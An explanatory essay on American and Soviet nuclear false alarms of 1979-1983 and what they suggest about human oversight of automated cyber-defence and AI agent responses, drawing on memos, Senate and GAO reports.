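# What Nuclear False Alarms Teach About Automatic Retaliation by Cyber and AI Systems

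## What is a false alarm, and when is a response automatic?

The United States and Russia run early warning systems of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detect missile launches and help officers judge what they mean. Several times since the Cold War began, such a system has reported a nuclear attack that was not happening, and people caught the error before anyone took irreversible action. Computer networks now have warning systems too, and some can respond to an intrusion without human involvement. In principle, that response can reach into someone else's machines. The nuclear false alarms are useful evidence of what lets people catch a machine's mistake, and therefore of what might be missing when a machine responds by itself.

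At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, the headquarters for American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines, and colleagues telephoned the command that had supplied the data. That command had no sign of any launch, and there were in fact no missiles. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, reconstructed the night for the Senate Armed Services Committee. More generally, when a screen shows an attack, a person or a machine must decide whether to believe it, as the controller had to that night.

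### Four stages

A response to an attack, whether by missile or through a network, goes through sensing, assessment, decision and action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command and control gives roughly these stages for the American system, which has to sense and assess what is happening, support the president's decision and transmit the orders. In 2014 the US Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency began a project on automated cyber defence, Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD). Its *Capability Based Architecture* similarly divides the handling of a cyber event into sensing, sense-making, decision-making and acting. Both lists resemble one from research on how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that automation can apply to four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing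 it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

| Stage | Missile warning | Cyber defence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A satellite picks up the heat of a rocket motor | A program records an unusual login |
| Assessment | Officers compare satellite and radar data and judge whether there is a threat | An analyst or a program judges whether the login is an intrusion |
| Decision | The president chooses whether to retaliate | A security team, or a rule it wrote earlier, picks a response |
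| Action | Crews launch | Software blocks the account, or strikes back |

A designer can automate any of these and leave the rest to people. Missile warning has always depended on machines for sensing, and Hart and Goldwater accepted that nobody could do the job without computers. They were reassured that trained people evaluated the data at every step and that only those people could order a response. In the sense that matters for false alarms, a response is automatic when no person has to approve it after an attack is reported, regardless of how much else computers do.

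Automating the earlier stages can still distort a decision that formally belongs to a person. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (2025) worries more about AI in neighbouring intelligence systems that shapes what leaders believe without their knowing it than about a machine with launch authority. He thinks governments understand the danger of giving a machine that authority and can prohibit it fairly easily. He also worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which he expects to be worst under time pressure.

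American rules cover these stages unevenly. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft does not ban using AI to pick nuclear targets. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review went further on paper by promising a human role in all actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it.

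### Why a sensitive detector raises false alarms

A false positive, or false alarm, is a warning of an attack that is not happening. A false negative is a real attack that the warning system misses. With nuclear weapons, either could be catastrophic. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop Again* that a false negative makes a nuclear first strike more likely to succeed.

Satellites detect the infrared signature of a burning missile motor and compare it with signatures from earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar signatures, so someone has to choose how close a match counts as a launch. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but can miss a missile with a faint or unusual plume. As long as signatures from missiles and other sources overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors, and designers who refuse to miss a single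 launch have to accept false alarms. Likewise, a program that monitors a network for data theft by flagging every large file transfer at night will also flag routine backups.

In 1979 American command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous launches, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 the numbers were 2,159 and 69. Hart and Goldwater counted only four occasions in the two years when officers called the next level of conference, which brings in people as senior as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nobody had ever convened the highest-level conference, which brings in the president.

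One of those four began with real missiles, which Soviet forces fired from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. The prediction of where one of them might land was unusual. The sensors had worked, but the meaning of the launch was still unclear. That was a matter for assessment, and a better sensor might not have resolved it.

Two of the others, in November 1979 and June 1980, came from false data inside the warning computers, so the choice of threshold did not matter. A faulty part can produce a missile warning when no sensor has detected anything. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which assesses the warning data, told the senators that computers or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. This was an estimate, because nobody had kept records before June 1980.

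Moving the alarm threshold reduces either false alarms or missed attacks, but increases the other. Reducing both requires better evidence, so the United States uses two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the missile's heat, and radar tracks the missile as a solid object. The military calls this dual phenomenology. It helps only to the extent that the sensors are independent, which means they detect different physical effects and send their data to users by separate routes, so that one fault cannot corrupt both.

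AI might also reduce both errors, which is part of Schwartz and Horowitz's case for automation. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, agrees that a model could recognise patterns faster than a person and so give leaders more time. But she objects that there are few nuclear crises to train it on, and that a model trained on other material may misread the signals in a real one. Both points can hold, because the thousands of harmless detections each year are plenty to train a model to recognise them, but there are no examples of a real nuclear attack on a country with a warning system.

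### How long there is to check

A long-range missile from Russia needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States. One from a submarine near the coast might arrive in half that time. To retaliate before impact, the United States would have to identify and assess the attack, communicate, decide and launch within that interval, according to the Congressional Research Service's account of the president's authority to launch. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of that time.

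Jeffrey Lewis, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, estimates that the American launch process takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles. If an incoming missile's flight lasts 30 minutes, that leaves 28 or 18 minutes for everything else, including finding out whether the attack is real. A 15-minute flight leaves 13 or 3.

Whether a government needs to hurry depends on when it means to fire, and there are three main possibilities.

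**Launch on warning** means launching after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. For example, a president would be launching on warning if he fired the silo missiles 20 minutes into the incoming missiles' 30-minute flight, based on satellite and radar data. Harold Brown, later Secretary of Defense, argued for the option in 1970 on the grounds that missiles in known silos are targets, and an enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to attack. In 1979 William Odom, a White House military adviser, argued against it because the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the silos were under attack. The National Security Archive (2019), which published Odom's memorandum, found that presidents kept the option regardless.

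**Launch under attack** is best used to mean launching after some warheads have exploded but while others are still on their way. Suppose missiles from nearby submarines destroy several bomber bases, and the president launches before the attacker's land-based missiles arrive fifteen minutes later. The explosions are evidence that a computer fault alone can't produce, but they leave very little time to respond. American documents often use the term differently. During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it the same way as launch on warning, while Russian specialists commonly use it for a strike after confirmed detonations.

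**Retaliation after the attack has ended**, or riding out the attack, gives a government more time to decide. If it waits to count the explosions, a false warning from a faulty computer chip cannot lead it to start a war. But some of its weapons, and people with authority to use them, must survive. Submarines at sea provide surviving weapons, and the Soviet system Perimeter was one attempt to deal with the possible loss of people with that authority. Robert McNamara, as Secretary of Defense, preferred to buy enough missiles that some would survive. According to a witness, he told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that took 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

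Early planners also distinguished between actions that could be reversed and those that could not. A National Security Council study from around 1960 noted that commanders could recall bombers but not missiles, and expressed doubt that the country should ever fire missiles on a warning alone. The crews who started their engines on 3 June 1980 could reverse that step, and they later shut the engines down.

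### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for human control comes from weapons policy, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons sets out the Pentagon's version. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. Security software on an office network, for example, cannot disconnect a server until an engineer clicks to approve. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it, so the software gives sixty seconds' notice and then disconnects the server if the engineer has not cancelled. With a human out of the loop, the software disconnects the server and the engineer reads about it in a log. If the engineer is asleep, the server stays connected in the first arrangement but is disconnected in the other two.

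Having a person "in the loop" does not guarantee that the person is informed. The Pentagon counts some guided missiles as "in the loop" because an operator picked the target, even though the missile guides itself there. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States has objected to the phrase at the United Nations, arguing that many weapons already in common use involve very little human interaction.

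A system works at machine speed when it completes an action in less time than a person needs to understand and stop it. A program that disconnects five hundred computers in two seconds is working at machine speed, even if the engineer's screen has a large cancel button. The engineer may be described as "on the loop" but in practice can't stop the program in time. A missile's flight is slow by comparison, though it still puts people under pressure. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported the same worry about conventional war from a hearing in Washington that September.

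Cyber defenders have a serious reason to want faster responses. The *Capability Based Architecture* says that responses are too slow to deal with all the alerts, largely because people take part in several of the four stages. IACD therefore moves defenders into a planning and approval role "on the loop". An organisation writes a procedure, called a playbook, for responding to a given event, and software carries it out. People still decide how to respond, but they do so before they have seen the event.

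The action the software takes matters at least as much as who approved it. Containment is a defensive step inside one's own network, such as disconnecting a laptop that seems infected from the office network. If the alarm was false, the laptop's user loses a morning's work. Hack-back means entering or damaging a computer outside one's own network in response to an attack, such as by deleting files on the server that the attack seemed to come from. If the attacker had broken into a hospital's server and used it to launch the attack, the defender would be deleting the hospital's files.

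An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, which it chooses itself. An agent told to investigate an alert might read the logs, write a script to search other machines and then block an account, even though nobody had listed those steps in a playbook. Shanahan expects that enforcing limits on what agents may do will be much harder than assigning them a task.

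The Pentagon directive behind the three "loop" categories requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that has never had a clear definition. The directive also exempts cyberspace capabilities, so it does not govern a military program that hacks back.

### Where missiles and cyberattacks differ

A missile launch is hard to hide. Cortino and Murphy describe satellites that detect it within minutes of liftoff and ground radars that then track the missile. Physics determines how long the rest of the flight takes, so officers who believe the warning know roughly where the missile came from and how many minutes they have.

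A cyberattack often has neither a visible launch point nor a known flight time. The intruder may have entered the network months before anyone noticed, and may be sending commands through computers that belong to uninvolved people in several countries. Attribution, which means establishing which machine, person or state carried out the attack, is therefore a separate step where defenders can make mistakes. A cyber alarm can be correct that an attack is under way and still lead a defender to strike the wrong party. The definition of a false positive fits missile warning well but does not cover that mistake. Cyber and nuclear risks are also connected. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI-enabled cyberattacks could disturb parts of the nuclear command system in a way that looks like an attack on it, and that the wrong country might be blamed.

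Other differences favour automation in cyber defence. Network defenders face real attacks all the time, so they can measure how often their alarms are right and adjust them, whereas missile warning crews have never had a real nuclear attack to test theirs against. Most of the quick responses a network defender wants are also containment steps, which a person can undo later. The nuclear comparison is a poor guide to those steps but fits hack-back better, because a strike on someone else's computer may do damage that the defender cannot reverse.

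## How did American computers report Soviet attacks in 1979 and 1980, and how were the errors caught?

On at least eight days between October 1979 and June 1980, American warning equipment reported missiles that were harmless or did not exist. How officers caught the errors depended on which sensors sent data to which screens, so this section first describes the network's layout.

### The warning network

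In the system that Hart and Goldwater describe, satellites would detect a real attack first. Coastal radars called PAVE PAWS would pick up missiles fired from submarines within minutes of launch. Several minutes later, the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) would pick up long-range missiles fired from land.

Officers at four command posts assessed the sensor data. NORAD's post was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) had one in Nebraska. The other two were the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon and its alternate at Fort Ritchie in Maryland. The satellites and PAVE PAWS sent data directly to all four. The remaining radars sent data only to NORAD, which analysed all the data and passed its results to the other posts. An officer at SAC would therefore see a submarine missile attack on two displays, one fed directly by sensors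 and the other by NORAD's computers, and this duplication later exposed the worst errors.

When something looked threatening or ambiguous, the posts conferred by telephone. The routine call, a missile display conference, ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. The next level, a threat assessment conference, could order steps to protect American forces, such as getting airborne command posts off the ground. The last level, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president.

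SAC could act before any of these conferences met, because its duty controller could send bomber crews to their aircraft on his own authority. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the reason to President Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980). SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but by 1980 they waited on the ground, so crews had to react to any missile warning, however unlikely.

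### When the sensors saw something real

Some false alarms began with a real object that the system misidentified. In October 1960, a BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which triggered a report of a missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), people quickly realized the report was false.

A similar mistake woke Colonel William Odom at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979. Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and the Pentagon had put him on a threat assessment conference. One of three West Coast radars had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski later that day that it was chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the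 system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

The radar, at Mount Hebo in Oregon, had picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Procedure required the Pentagon duty officer to place another kind of call, known as NUCFLASH, to Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom thought he could have put the president on the line instantly, but the data would have been too uncertain to support any decision.

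Breaking the rule was the right choice that night, but waiting for the impact time to pass is a low-risk test only when the warning shows one missile heading for open water. Waiting would be reckless if the screen showed hundreds of missiles aimed at command posts.

People who heard the words "high confidence" on the telephone may also have misunderstood them. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff recorded alarms the following March, they listed confidence in the system separately from NORAD's assessment of the threat. NORAD may therefore have meant only that the radar was working properly. Odom recalled another high-confidence report from a different radar a few weeks earlier. That report was also accurate, and the object was again falling space debris.

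In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, and the possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Strategic Air Command changed its readiness, and two minutes later a threat assessment conference began. It lasted five minutes, until the missiles came down in Kamchatka. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) thought that the duty officers might have avoided the conference but that calling it was prudent.

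### The test attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet missile attack, and the simulation got into the live warning display. The display showed a raid on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses how closely it matched what operators expected of an all-out attack. The same warning appeared at SAC and at the Pentagon, so a controller who phoned another post to check would have been told that the missiles appeared there too.

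In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded a memo containing Brown's account to Carter through Brzezinski. According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within sixty seconds because they could see data directly from the sensors. NORAD's staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites and radars were operating normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, and the participants dismissed the attack less than six minutes after the first alarm.

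The officers had to know that the sensors were working, since a broken satellite would also have shown no launches. Once they knew that, the fact that two kinds of sensor had detected nothing was strong evidence against a raid of that size.

It is less clear how long NORAD itself took to recognize the false alarm, and what it first concluded. According to the headline on records the National Security Archive published in 2020, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also gives eight minutes, but says that NORAD was by then confident that *no* attack was under way. The foundation's version fits better with the fact that nobody convened the conference that would have brought in the president. If the Archive's headline is right, the command responsible for judging the warning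 still believed it after other posts had recognized it as false, and Brown did not tell Carter so.

Even in the better version, the eight minutes would take up more than half the time available for checking and deciding if a missile's flight lasted 15 minutes. Lewis estimates that time at 13 minutes at most.

Brown also had reasons to sound calm. He called the episode reassuring overall and closed his memo with points to stress to Congress, reporters and allies. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, called the explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and complained that it was impossible to work out what had happened. Carter wrote on his copy that this was a serious mistake and that someone should have told him immediately. Both comments appear in the source notes to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, a volume of the State Department's documentary history.

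In the meantime, NORAD had launched ten fighters in response to the warning, and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, had taken off without the president. Brown conceded that the procedures for launching both needed work, but he insisted that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that nobody had raised the alert level of nuclear forces. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says instead that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's memo is the better source on this point because he wrote it within two weeks and had access to the commanders, though he was not neutral.

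Nobody ever worked out exactly how the test data got into the warning system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD gave the question to a board that worked much like an aircraft accident inquiry (NORAD, 1980). After four months, NORAD's commander still could not tell Air Force leaders whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. The National Security Archive found that NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

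Brown told Carter that a new rule had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. The rule barred anyone from connecting a test computer to the main system without first coordinating with and warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, test data entered the live system on two consecutive days. On 5 March 1980, a computer at a new radar site mistook a simulated target for a real one. On 6 March, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data out as real.

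The new rule had failed to keep test data out, but its precautions let people recognise the data. Before the 6 March test, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), organisers had notified every participant 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights at NORAD and opened a telephone line between all the users. Everyone involved knew at once what had gone wrong, and no forces reacted.

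### Brzezinski's night call

The best-known story about these alarms is hard to match to a particular one. Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski told him to confirm the launch and the targets, and to make sure SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he meant to telephone the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing.

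Gates blamed exercise tapes in the computer, which suggests the call came in November 1979, and the National Security Archive used that date in 2012. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June alarm, which ran from about 2:25 to 2:58 a.m. The numbers roughly fit too, because SAC's screen that night showed 200 submarine missiles and then 2,020 land-based ones. Odom was also listening to the Pentagon's conference call, which he later described as "eerie".

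Brown did not mention such a call in his main memos to Carter about the two alarms. Gates was retelling another man's memory in a 1996 book, and the story may combine details from both nights. It is weak evidence of how close anyone came to waking the president.

### A failing chip, May and June 1980

On 28 May 1980 a display at SAC showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same moment the alternate command center showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert over something so brief, but NORAD's technicians began to investigate.

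Six days later, the numbers stayed on the screens longer. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a research website on nuclear weapons, reconstructs the night of 3 June from Brown's memo, the Senate report and a NORAD chronology. The accounts disagree on details, so some of the times are approximate.

| Time, 3 June | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
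| 2:27 | SAC sends its alert crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | With the screen clear, SAC has the crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
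| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command launches its airborne command post |
| 2:54 | NORAD issues its formal "no" |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Shortly after the first conference began, the Pentagon's display changed again, now showing that 220 land-based missiles had all landed. Officers there had reason to doubt this because their building was undamaged.

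Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had recognised the data as wrong within minutes, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence that a real launch would produce, and the counts differed widely between posts. SAC was seeing thousands of missiles, while the Pentagon was seeing none or a few hundred.

Only the first of these reasons was available in November 1979. The simulated raid was designed to follow a plausible plan, and several command posts saw it at the same time. That makes November the more troubling case, even though the alarm was shorter. A random fault tends to produce nonsense that an experienced officer can recognise by eye, but a good simulation contains nothing odd to notice. In November, officers had to rely almost entirely on the direct line to the sensors to catch the error.

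### How procedure spread the error

Brown told Carter that the right people had recognised the June error within two or three minutes. Ending the alarm still took 33 minutes, and part of the military response came after everyone had stopped believing in the attack.

The threat assessment conference is the strangest step. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon duty officer called it to close the incident and make sure all parties knew there was no threat. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes that explanation as much too generous and questions why the officer could not have ended the matter earlier, without moving to a higher-level conference. Brown's memo gives another reason, that the conference was held to request an assessment from NORAD. But according to NORAD's own chronology, it had called the information false nine minutes before the conference began.

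Pacific Command launched its airborne command post because a threat assessment conference had convened, even though the call was meant at least partly to calm everyone and its organisers already knew that the reported attack was false. Hart and Goldwater place the take-off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, slightly later than NORAD's chronology does. The aircraft stayed up for several hours.

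In Washington the president's emergency aircraft received the same warning and taxied into take-off position. By then the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's displays, and a senior watch officer ordered the plane to hold, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later. No sensor had detected a missile, but the other aircraft took off.

None of this was a step towards retaliation. Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's decision to start the bombers' engines, since the crews would have had very few minutes to escape a real attack. They worried more about the "air of confusion" that followed. If stray data came just before a real attack, controllers might still be looking for the fault when the missiles arrived. Brown feared that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real warning.

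### Why NORAD could not see its own message

When SAC telephoned NORAD on 3 June, NORAD's own display showed no attack. Brown explained why in his 7 June memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD's main computers analysed the sensor data correctly, and a minicomputer then converted the results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD's display did not receive its information through the minicomputer, so an error in that machine could reach the other command posts without appearing at NORAD.

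The design of the messages made the fault much worse. NORAD sent test messages continuously so that the other command posts could tell the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so a count of 000 submarine missiles could become 002 or 200. The chip did this at random, so the command posts saw different numbers at different times.

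Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces points out that stray 2s cannot easily account for the 9,000 missiles of 28 May, or for the 6 that the Pentagon's screen showed on 6 June. Investigators examined the chip and its circuit board, ruled out tarnish as a cause and still blamed the chip. In July Brown reported that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

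### The failed repair of 6 June

After the first long alarm, NORAD's programmers installed software to recognise a repeat of the error and interrupt the message. It did not work, according to the Department of Defense memo, because it failed to identify the new error immediately. Engineers had not yet found the underlying fault, and as late as 5 June the White House fact sheet described the cause as undetermined.

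NORAD had gone back to the computer configuration of 3 June to reproduce the error and find its source, so the suspect minicomputer was still sending live messages to command posts that could launch aircraft. The error came back on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and a few seconds later the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate center's showed 2,020.

The telephone response was faster for the second alarm. By then the command posts had set up a permanent voice link so that an officer could overrule a false display immediately. NORAD gave its formal "no" about three and a half minutes after the first number appeared, compared with 29 minutes on 3 June, and the Pentagon's conference ended soon afterwards. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) recorded the same day that the alarm never reached a threat assessment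 conference.

SAC's bomber crews started their engines anyway. Their controllers knew that the system had falsely reported missiles three days earlier, but their instructions required them to alert the crews on any indication of an attack. SAC kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the conference ended. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes this delay as hard to justify, though it is easier to understand because false numbers were still appearing for most of that time.

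In November Brown had called the warning system fundamentally sound. On 7 June he told Carter that the latest failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He still trusted the people in the system, and he assured the president that there were enough safeguards to prevent offensive action based on false information.

### What NORAD changed

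NORAD first switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. This took the faulty minicomputer out of use, but officers lost some of the displays they used to assess an attack in detail. Hart and Goldwater list the more lasting repairs that followed.

Programmers added checks that traced each message through its preparation to make sure the output matched the input. NORAD's command post got a display of what NORAD was sending to everyone else. NORAD also stopped testing its lines with blank attack warnings. The new test messages reported only the state of the communications system, and any message containing a number of missiles set off an alert at NORAD.

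SAC also changed its instructions. Under most conditions, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with data arriving directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. The officer already had both displays, and on 3 and 6 June the direct sensor display had correctly shown no attack, but the old instructions had not required anyone to check it first. Later that month, the Joint Chiefs of Staff extended the rule, telling commanders not to move forces on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed them.

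The Air Force built a $16 million facility in Colorado Springs for testing away from the live system. NORAD had wanted a separate computer for this before the November alarm.

In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom wanted to go further and urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission, because he did not think the Joint Chiefs and SAC should be left to review the problems alone. He also wanted command arrangements that could survive a large attack, so that a president could respond at a time he chose rather than in "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". Better screens would make an error easier to catch within those minutes, but these arrangements would have made it less important to catch it so quickly.

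### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, took a harsher view than Hart and Goldwater, who had written that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) asserted that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", but offered little evidence for that. The report is more useful on the technical causes. It traced the November and June alarms to procedural errors and a lack of software checks on outgoing messages. GAO judged that those alarms had been preventable and that the repairs should prevent a repeat. It did not expect repairs to prevent alarms from ambiguous objects like the one over Oregon, because no designer could anticipate every exception.

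GAO also disagreed with Senators Hart and Goldwater, who blamed slow purchasing rules for NORAD's poor computers. It found no rule that had caused the failures or the delays. Instead, it blamed divided management and a 1970 decision to make NORAD use standard military computers, which lacked the capacity for the work. As a result, NORAD had put off 49 specific missile warning requirements by 1978. GAO testified in 1981 that the Air Force had nevertheless accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the test attack appeared on NORAD's screens.

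Four years later, false events were still occurring, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), although NORAD had dealt with the specific faults behind the earlier ones. NORAD had once expected replacement computers by 1987, but they would not be ready until as late as 1992. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1986) reported that, in the meantime, NORAD was making its own spare parts for machines the manufacturer no longer supported, and that many software changes took 18 to 24 months.

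GAO also found that NORAD's computers and those at the other three command posts processed and displayed warning data differently. It warned that this could briefly confuse officers about the size of a real attack. The differences would also make a false alarm harder to recognise. In June 1980 officers had treated the disagreement between their screens as a sign that the data were wrong, but that sign is much less reliable if the screens can disagree when everything is working.

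## How much depended on Stanislav Petrov in 1983?

In the American false alarms, officers could check a false display against data directly from satellites and radars. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning computer reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had much less to check the report against, but he correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. Popular accounts often credit him with preventing a nuclear war, as the title of NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* suggests.

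There is less evidence about the 1983 alarm than about the American ones. Carter's officials wrote memos within days, but Pavel Podvig (2025), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, notes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that there are virtually no documents on Soviet accidents. Accounts of that night rely mostly on Petrov's own interviews, along with memoirs and semi-official histories.

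### How sunlight could look like a missile

The alarm came from Oko ("eye"), a satellite system that had formally entered service in December 1982. Its sensors could detect a burning rocket motor against black space but not against the Earth. The designers therefore used elongated orbits that carried each satellite almost 40,000 kilometres up, where it viewed the American missile fields close to the edge of the Earth's disc. A missile climbing from those fields would soon appear against space.

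Podvig (2002) calculates in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that each satellite was in the right position for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four. Seven were working in September 1983. The Soviet Union chose these orbits partly because it lacked good sensors for looking straight down, and partly because a satellite parked high over the Americas would have been out of sight of any control station on Soviet soil.

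The grazing angle was also meant to keep out sunlight. Light reflected from the ground or low clouds crosses a long stretch of air to reach the satellite, and the air absorbs much of the infrared. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed how this protection could have failed. High clouds sit above most of the absorbing air. Near the autumn equinox, the sun could also line up with the missile fields and a satellite, so that clouds reflected its light like mirrors instead of scattering it. They calculated that when the alarm sounded, a line from Cosmos 1382, the satellite on watch, through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana pointed straight at the sun. The computer then counted more launches as other clouds reflected sunlight.

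Forden and his co-authors call it a guess that sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused the alarm, and they did not know whether there were high clouds over Montana that day. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting, which supports sunlight as the cause but doesn't confirm the clouds. Forden's team also points out that from 1984 the Soviet Union kept a backup satellite watching from a different direction. This is weak support, because the Soviet Union had registered the satellite's orbital position in 1981, two years before the alarm. The London think tank Chatham House says that readings from other Oko satellites matched the first warning, which counts against the reconstruction because a mirror-like reflection would not normally reach several satellites in different places.

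American satellites also guarded against reflections by scanning each patch of ground every ten seconds. Forden and colleagues explain that a missile would usually have moved to another patch between scans, while a reflection would have moved little.

### What Petrov knew

Petrov was in charge of the night shift at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control centre southwest of Moscow. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that a siren went off and the word "launch" lit up on a red screen, with the reliability of the warning rated "highest". A minute later the siren sounded again. After the fifth reported launch, the computer changed its alert from "launch" to "missile strike".

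Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. Other operators could not confirm any missiles, but under their instructions they were a support service and Petrov was to rely on the computer. Their failure to see missiles was also poor evidence that there were none, because the pictures they watched came from the same satellites as the alarm and, according to Chatham House, bad weather had made a visual check impossible.

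Soviet ground radar couldn't quickly confirm or rule out an attack either, because it could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, about 15 minutes before impact. Physics Today lists the lack of radar detections among the reasons to doubt the warning, but even in a real attack, radar would have detected nothing during the first half of a 30-minute flight.

Petrov therefore had to rely on what he knew about American strategy and the Oko warning system. He expected any American first strike to be massive, and decided that nobody would start a war with just five missiles. He also found it odd that they all appeared to come from one base. He knew that Oko was new and unreliable, and according to Chatham House, he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. The strength of the warning also bothered him, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that a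 real launch could have passed them all in those conditions.

The small number of missiles was probably Petrov's best argument that the warning was false, and that number was luck. If sunlight reflecting off clouds had registered as two hundred missiles instead of five, the warning would have looked much more like the attack he had been trained to expect. NORAD's test data had looked like a large attack in November 1979.

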